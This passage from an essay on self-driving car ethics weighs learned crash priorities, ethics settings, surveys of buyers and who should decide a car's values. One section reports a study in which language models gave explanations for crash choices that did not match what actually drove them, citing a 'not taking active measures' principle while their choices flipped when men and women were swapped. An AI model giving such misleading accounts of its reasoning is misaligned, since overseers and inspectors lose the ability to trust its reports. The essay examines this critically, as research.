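The team compared the network's choices with two sets of labels. The "utilitarian" label was the response that would hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" label was always to hold course. The network learned the Kantian label reliably, but a program could do that without any information about the scenario, because the label never changes. The team treats this result only as a check that the training worked. The label is also a crude version of Kant's view, since he objected to using people merely as a means. Following the label literally would keep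 the car on course even if the next lane were empty.

With human feedback, the network matched the utilitarian label in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When the team removed the feedback and used only a reward they had written, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the network learned "human ethics as humans practice it, not as philosophers define it."

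There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. Swerving left was the correct utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the network trained on feedback never swerved left. A program that always did so would have scored 50 per cent overall. If the raters disliked redirecting harm, that could explain why the network often held its course, but not why it swerved right but never left. According to one of the paper's captions, the reward model overfitted to "human preference noise", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it learned the raters' ethics faithfully.

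Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation, because the utilitarian label counts only pedestrians. A path that killed the passengers and spared every pedestrian would be scored as correct, so a network that had learned to sacrifice its passengers should often have matched the label.

The two accuracy figures may not be directly comparable either. A score of 90.3 per cent is impossible on 40 scenarios, since 36 correct answers would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5. That score is also the highest reached during training, whereas the other figure is from the end of training.

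Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to these two raters, and that they kept no statistics on agreement among the people who checked the labels. The study shows that a network trained on human comparisons can end up far from a written rule. But it can't show whether the raters' values or a fault in the training caused this, and it provides almost no evidence about what people in general prefer. The more accurate version wasn't free of values either, because it reflected the views of the researchers who wrote the rule about pedestrians instead of those of the two raters.

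### Asking a language model

Language models already contribute to some driving systems. Waymo uses one, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and NVIDIA used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label driving clips. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, and neither company describes asking one whom to hit. But researchers have given many language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

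*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models match people's answers more closely. But a model that matched the players perfectly would share their preference for people of high social status, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean better moral decisions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer such dilemmas because of their safety training. The researchers then selected moral preferences and trained models towards them. What developers reward therefore partly determines whether a model answers and what it answers.

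A model's explanation of its choice can also be misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including some that their makers have since replaced. In one dilemma, holding course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to hold course and explained that it was following a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The principle would have required holding course again, but a preference for sparing women would explain both choices. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

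Such cases were a minority. The researchers had other models predict how each model would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, removing between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. But some explanations misled every predictor: 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 per cent for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. These rates also cover medical and business questions, so they don't show how often explanations of crash decisions mislead.

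### Same code, different teachers

Learning systems complicate the earlier two-designer test for value judgements, because designers with different values might accept the same training code but would disagree about what data to train the system on.

In the earlier crash with three paths, the designer who counts expected deaths would label going right as correct, the one who follows maximin would choose going left, and the one who opposes redirecting harm would choose staying. Each could train an identical network on thousands of similar crashes and report nearly perfect accuracy, but the three cars would take different paths. Accuracy measures only how well a network reproduces its labels. If the designers used raters instead, they would have to decide whom to recruit and what to ask. If they used recorded driving, they would have to decide whose driving to copy.

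Elluswamy is probably right that people can convey some values better through examples than through rules, but values learned this way are harder to find and correct. An inspector can read a weight in a cost function, and an engineer can change it quickly. With a learned network, the inspector has to infer priorities from the car's behavior in many tests, and the engineer has to retrain the network or add an overriding rule. Elluswamy points out that engineers can ask Tesla's network in plain language why it made a decision. If its answers are like those of the models that Mayne and colleagues tested, they will often help, but an inspector couldn't safely rely on them without also checking what the car does when the people in its path swap places.

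## Choosing a moral tradition, and who may choose it

Whether engineers write a car's priorities by hand or train them into a network, they could have given it different priorities that were equally consistent. In this respect, setting up a car is like adopting a legal system or a moral tradition. England and a US state that follows the Model Penal Code both have a workable law of homicide, but they would probably differ on how to treat a driver who kills one person to save five. A country can't adopt a neutral legal system, and the comparison suggests that a car can't have neutral priorities either.

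The British economist Owen Barder wrote in a blog post, *Google and the Trolley Problem*, that one option is to let the market decide, so that he could buy a utilitarian car while a reader might prefer the deontological model. He asked whether letting people drive a car that reflects their ethical choices is a matter of religious freedom. He also imagined a normal car that protects everyone equally and shows its passengers ads, and a premium version that protects its owner at the expense of other road users.

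### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is right that facts alone don't settle the choice. In the earlier crash with three paths, the designers who counted expected deaths, followed maximin or refused to redirect harm agreed on the risks but chose different paths. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez consider several ways a designer might try to avoid picking a moral theory, such as following majority opinion or the professional code of taxi drivers or engineers. But neither public opinion nor professional agreement makes an answer right, and professional codes tend to include only uncontroversial principles, which are little help in a dilemma.

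However, moral traditions agree about most driving decisions. Utilitarians and Kantians both want a car to brake for a child and to ignore a pedestrian's race, so a test drive might not reveal any difference between Barder's two models.

A moral tradition is also less specific than a program, so choosing one doesn't settle what a car will do. Suppose a buyer orders the deontological model, and it is heading for five pedestrians. If it swerves, it will hit a sixth beside the road. A deontologist who follows Foot would program it to swerve, while one who thinks a car must never redirect danger would program it to stay in its lane.

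Legal systems leave details open too, but they have judges to fill them in. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues discuss Patrick Lin's example of a car that stops at a fallen branch because the law forbids it to cross a double yellow line. A human driver would probably go round the branch if nobody was coming. The example seems to show that cars need ethics as well as law, but Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply that courts often apply old laws to new situations, and that many legal systems allow a minor violation to prevent a greater harm. They are right about courts, but a judge decides afterwards, on the facts of one case, whereas someone must set beforehand how likely it must be that the other lane is empty before the car may cross.

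People can also criticise a tradition from within and change it, as Thomson did when she decided that the passer-by may not turn the trolley after all. A company can change its software much faster, perhaps overnight in every car it has sold. But pedestrians may not know what has changed, and they have no obvious way to object.

The most important difference is authority. Suppose a design team and a parliament choose the same weight for a passenger's life. The cars would behave the same way, but a cyclist who disagreed with the parliament could read its debates, vote against its members and perhaps challenge the law in court. She may have no such power over the design team, especially if she has never bought one of its cars. The comparison with traditions therefore helps explain why there is no neutral setting, but it doesn't show that whoever writes the software may choose the setting.

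This also makes religious freedom a poor model for buying a car. Religious freedom mainly protects people's choices about their own lives, and doesn't normally entitle a believer to put strangers' lives at risk. A car's priorities apply to everyone it might hit, including people who reject them.

### Letting the owner decide

Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, thinks the choice should normally belong to the car's user. He regards a car that follows a designer's moral choice as a "moral proxy" acting on somebody's behalf, and he wants designers to build in options. He draws on medical ethics, in which doctors explain the possible treatments and patients decide. This is a good argument against a manufacturer that would sacrifice its passengers without telling them. But a patient who refuses an operation mainly risks her own life, whereas a passenger who chooses to survive in the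 tunnel chooses that the child will die. In a talk on the Moral Machine, John Harris objected that drivers, whether human or machine, aren't automatically entitled to impose risk or death on innocent road users.

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose an adjustable control that sets how a car weighs its passengers' lives against other people's. At one end, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, and at the other end it always saves its passengers. In the middle, everyone counts equally, and the car takes the path with the fewest deaths.

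Since the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, they also describe a continuous version. If the knob is at *x*, a passenger's life has a weight of *x* and anyone else's has 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the person's risk of death and takes the path with the lower score. Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 0.5 chance of dying and going straight gives a pedestrian a 0.9 chance. With the knob at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28, and the car would hit the pedestrian. An impartial car would swerve in both cases.

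The weights can become extreme near the selfish end. In the table's scenario, going straight is certain to kill a pedestrian, and swerving carries some risk for the passenger.

| Knob position | How many times as much the passenger's life counts | The car hits the pedestrian if swerving gives the passenger a risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

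Contissa and colleagues doubt that the most selfish settings would be legal. They would have each legal system decide how selfish a setting may be, and they think a manufacturer should be liable if its knob allows an illegal choice. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, because these put other people at greater risk. Higher premiums might discourage some owners, but those who could afford them could still pay for extra protection that endangers pedestrians.

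Their main legal argument for the knob is that it returns the decision to someone whose own life is at stake. They suggest that the passenger who sets the knob could sometimes plead necessity, as a driver might, depending on the country. But they question whether the defence would cover a passenger who avoided a 2 per cent risk to himself by having the car kill someone else.

The knob doesn't let owners choose all the values, either. When the passenger is in no danger and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths whatever the knob's position. They argue that because somebody chooses the setting in advance, staying on course is as deliberate as swerving. An owner who thinks a car shouldn't redirect danger onto a bystander couldn't use the knob to express that view. The knob's designers have already adopted a largely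 utilitarian approach, and the owner can adjust only one number within it.

### Why owners might want a compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that it would be in everyone's interest to give up the choice of setting. If each owner picks a setting, they expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In their example, which Pan (2022) summarises in *Autonomous cars*, one person travels alone in one car and two travel together in another, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one alone.

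Suppose that a car carrying one person and a car carrying two are about to crash, that everyone in one of the cars will die, and that each car has an equal chance of controlling which one. If both cars are set to minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If both are set to protect their own occupants, one person dies when the car with two people controls the outcome and two die when the other car does, an average of 1.5 deaths. The table extends the example to show the risk of death for Johanna, one of the three people, under each combination of settings.

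| Johanna's setting | The other two minimise deaths | The other two protect their own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect her own car's occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the others choose, Johanna is safer if her car protects its occupants. The others can reason the same way, and if all do, each has a 1/2 risk of death instead of 1/3. Even an owner who would prefer to minimise deaths may switch once she realises that selfish owners are taking advantage of her. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

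Like the earlier arguments from equal risk, this one is weaker if people don't have equal chances of being in each position. Suppose Johanna always travels alone. In this kind of crash, the compulsory setting would kill her every time, while she would have an even chance of surviving if every car protected its occupants. For somebody who always shared a car, the compulsory setting would reduce the risk of death from 1/2 to zero. It still gives the fewest deaths overall, but Johanna could no longer accept it out of self-interest. She would need a moral reason, such as the view that a fair rule doesn't depend on which position she occupies.

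In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory ethics settings. He expects most owners to choose selfishly, and cites a poll in which 64 per cent of people would have sacrificed a child to save themselves. He argues that selfish settings violate the deontological ban on using people merely as means, and that they fail by utilitarian standards because they favour some people and cause more deaths. A compulsory setting avoids the selfishness, but he objects that it has the state make a life-or-death decision that individuals should make for themselves, and that it still sacrifices some people for others. He adds that a democratic vote wouldn't make this right, since majorities can be wrong.

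He also thinks utilitarians should worry about the side effects of a compulsory setting. He compares the setting to Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. Each death would save at least two patients, but everyone might live in terror of being picked. It's hard to predict whether people would fear cars the same way. The people picked in the lottery would otherwise have been safe, while road users already accept some risk of dying in traffic, and a compulsory setting would lower that risk for many of them. A survey could help measure the fear, but a utilitarian would still have to weigh it against the lives saved.

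Bracanović proposes a car with no rules for choosing one human life over another. This would prevent a manufacturer from selling protection to the rich or ranking people by age. But the car's default behavior, such as braking, would still affect who is harmed. Leaving out an ethics setting may be a good policy, but it needs a moral defense, which Bracanović gives.

### What buyers want

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys to find out whether people would buy a car that might sacrifice them (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016). The 1,928 participants all lived in the United States, and each received 25 cents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In most of the questions, a car could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger.

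| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save just one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each car, if a family member were with you? | 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects passengers |
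| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car with and without such a law? | 21 with the law, 59 without it |

The results for studies 3, 4 and 6 are medians, and studies 3, 5 and 6 used scales that went up to 100. Together, the results suggest that people admire a car that sacrifices its passenger for the greater good and want others to have one, but would rather not own one themselves, which is the temptation Johanna faces.

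Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be the only way to get people into cars that minimise deaths, but that it could also put them off self-driving cars altogether. Suppose that switching every car to self-driving would prevent 30,000 deaths a year, and that a compulsory death-minimising setting would prevent another 100 a year. If the requirement delayed the switch by one year, the setting would take 300 years to make up for the lives lost. These figures are illustrative, but the setting matters in very few crashes, so even a short delay could outweigh its benefit. A government that dropped the requirement for this reason would be following the same utilitarian principle that had made the setting attractive.

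People who approve of the sacrifice but oppose a law requiring it aren't necessarily hypocritical. In study 5, participants typically rated the sacrifice at about 70 out of 100 for morality, and few of them can have expected to be the passenger. Someone can believe that a good person would give up his life for ten strangers and also that the state should not force him to. Many people likewise think that donating a kidney is good but that the state should not require it.

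The surveys are a weaker guide to what people will buy. Participants paid nothing, had never owned such a car, and read about crashes in which the outcome was certain. Some of the gap in study 6 may reflect a dislike of government regulation in general. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a new public issue and may not last.

Later studies suggest that the answers depend on whose position people imagine themselves in. In the experiments reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's perspective were the least willing. Everyone became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but those who took the passenger's perspective remained somewhat reluctant.

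In a series of experiments for a doctoral thesis, Martin found the opposite of the 2016 result. Participants wanted to buy and ride in the utilitarian car they judged to be moral, even when a family member was involved. According to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Martin and colleagues suggest that the conflict may disappear when people explicitly consider the crash from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's perspective.

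Martin's experiments and the 2016 surveys asked people to think about the crash in different ways, so the experiments don't show that the surveys were wrong. The surveys may better predict sales, since customers are unlikely to be asked to imagine being hit by the car they are buying. Martin's questions may better predict what people would accept after thinking about the issue. A government that wanted to respect buyers' preferences would have to decide which of these preferences to respect, and whether people should have more say as buyers than as pedestrians.

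### Letting the manufacturer decide

The practical case for letting manufacturers choose is that they know what their cars can detect and how well the cars can brake or swerve. They can test a rule in simulation before using it on the road, correct it when it goes wrong, and apply it consistently. They may also have to pay compensation if the rule is careless. If nobody else specifies a rule, manufacturers will have to, since they can't sell a car whose behaviour in a crash is undefined.

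But these are mostly reasons to trust manufacturers with the engineering. Knowing how likely a swerve is to kill a cyclist doesn't give a company special insight into how much risk the cyclist should bear. Market pressure would also push manufacturers to put passengers first, Contissa and colleagues point out, because passengers buy or rent the cars. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gerdes and Thornton, describes protecting occupants as the dominant approach in vehicle design, with a few exceptions, such as measures to make collisions less harmful to pedestrians. In Stanford CIS's *Give your car a conscience*, Lin told an interviewer, "We definitely can't leave it up to manufacturers to do what they want."

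Even a conscientious company would find it hard to act alone. If its cars minimised deaths while its competitors' cars protected their occupants, its customers would face the highest risk in Johanna's table, 2/3. Companies could agree on a common standard, but each would be tempted to break it, and a manufacturer abroad might never join. A company that wanted to treat pedestrians fairly might therefore prefer a law that applied to all its competitors too.

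Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would go further and treat all the automated cars in a territory as a single fleet under one set of rules. They expect companies to prefer separate fleets, each with its own "code of ethics", and think society should resist this. Common rules would also make the cars easier to coordinate, for instance on motorways where one system controls all the traffic. But a mistake in those rules would affect every car at once. Separate fleets would also let regulators compare the results of different designs.

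### Is the question moral or political?

If owners, buyers and manufacturers should not have the final say, that leaves a public authority. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that writers on trolley cases had treated the problem as one for moral philosophy, which is about how individuals should act, when it belongs to political philosophy, which is about how to arrange society when people disagree. He was more interested in ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning left through oncoming traffic, than in dilemmas. A program that controls how thousands of cars handle a crossing affects a city far more than one driver's habits do, so it is in effect a public policy.

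Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt, who objected to algorithms based on a single moral doctrine, suggest that an authority might use another of Rawls's ideas, public reason. Reasonable people in a free society have different religions and philosophies, so the state should justify its most important rules with reasons that all of them could accept. Brändle and Schmidt would start from moral beliefs that people share despite these differences, and develop them into a policy through public reasoning.

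This would rule out some proposals. A government couldn't defend a cost function by saying that only total happiness matters, or that scripture forbids steering, because many reasonable citizens reject those premises. It could appeal to the equal importance of every life, which would exclude Barder's premium car. But public reason may not settle whether to kill one person to save five. People with very different philosophies can accept that five deaths are worse than one and that nobody should kill an uninvolved person. Both reasons seem to pass the test, so somebody would still have to weigh them.

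Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues separate politics from morality more sharply, and criticise Himmelreich for treating his political questions as part of the ethics of automated vehicles. On their account, people face a moral question when they ask what they should do about other people's interests, and a political one when they ask "What shall we do?" about their community's goals and the means to achieve them. In one of Himmelreich's examples, a passenger who is late for a meeting could pay to override some of the car's safety features. Whether she should pay is a moral question, while whether the law should allow anyone to pay is a political one.

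They think a human driver whose brakes fail may face a moral dilemma, but an automated car doesn't, because it can't wonder what to do. The lawmaker who regulates its software isn't in an emergency, and her own family isn't in the car, so they think she should look for the rule that best serves the community's general goals. Citizens' moral opinions matter to her as social facts that affect which rules will work, but she doesn't need to decide which are correct.

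One advantage of this view is that it explains what to do if somebody discovers the correct moral theory. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues imagine philosophers finding it and informing the government. Other experts would almost certainly give incompatible advice, and deciding how to handle the disagreement would be a political problem. The same would apply if a computer made the discovery.

However, a political decision still depends on values, because a parliament needs goals before it can look for the best means to them. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues don't suggest otherwise. They accept that communities may rank safety and freedom differently, citing societies that put the freedom to own guns above security. They treat finding out how a community ranks its goals as a mainly empirical task. This is plausible where nearly everyone agrees, but a divided community may have no settled ranking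 for researchers to find. If half the citizens want cars to save the larger group and half want them never to redirect danger, the parliament will create a priority when it votes.

Their own example also depends on a value judgement. They suggest that a parliament could reasonably aim to save as many lives as possible and require cars to give priority to pedestrians, as the weaker side. They deny that this would favour any part of society, because anyone can walk one day and travel by car the next. But some people can't afford a car, and others can hardly walk. The rule may well be fair to all of them, but a lawmaker would have to argue that it is, and it's hard to see how she could do so without moral reasons.

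Calling the question political therefore changes who should answer it and how they should justify the answer. This helps because a legislature can hear from cyclists and wheelchair users as well as car buyers, and can change the rule if people object. But a legislature may avoid the hardest part of the question, as Germany's did in 2021 when it left open whether a car should save the larger group.

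Public authorities could also give owners a limited choice. A law might let them set the ethical knob anywhere between altruistic and impartial, but no further towards selfish. Johanna could then volunteer to take more risk than the law required, but couldn't reduce her risk by shifting it onto strangers. The law would still need rules to protect her passengers, because an altruistic setting would put them at risk too, and a child can't meaningfully agree to that.
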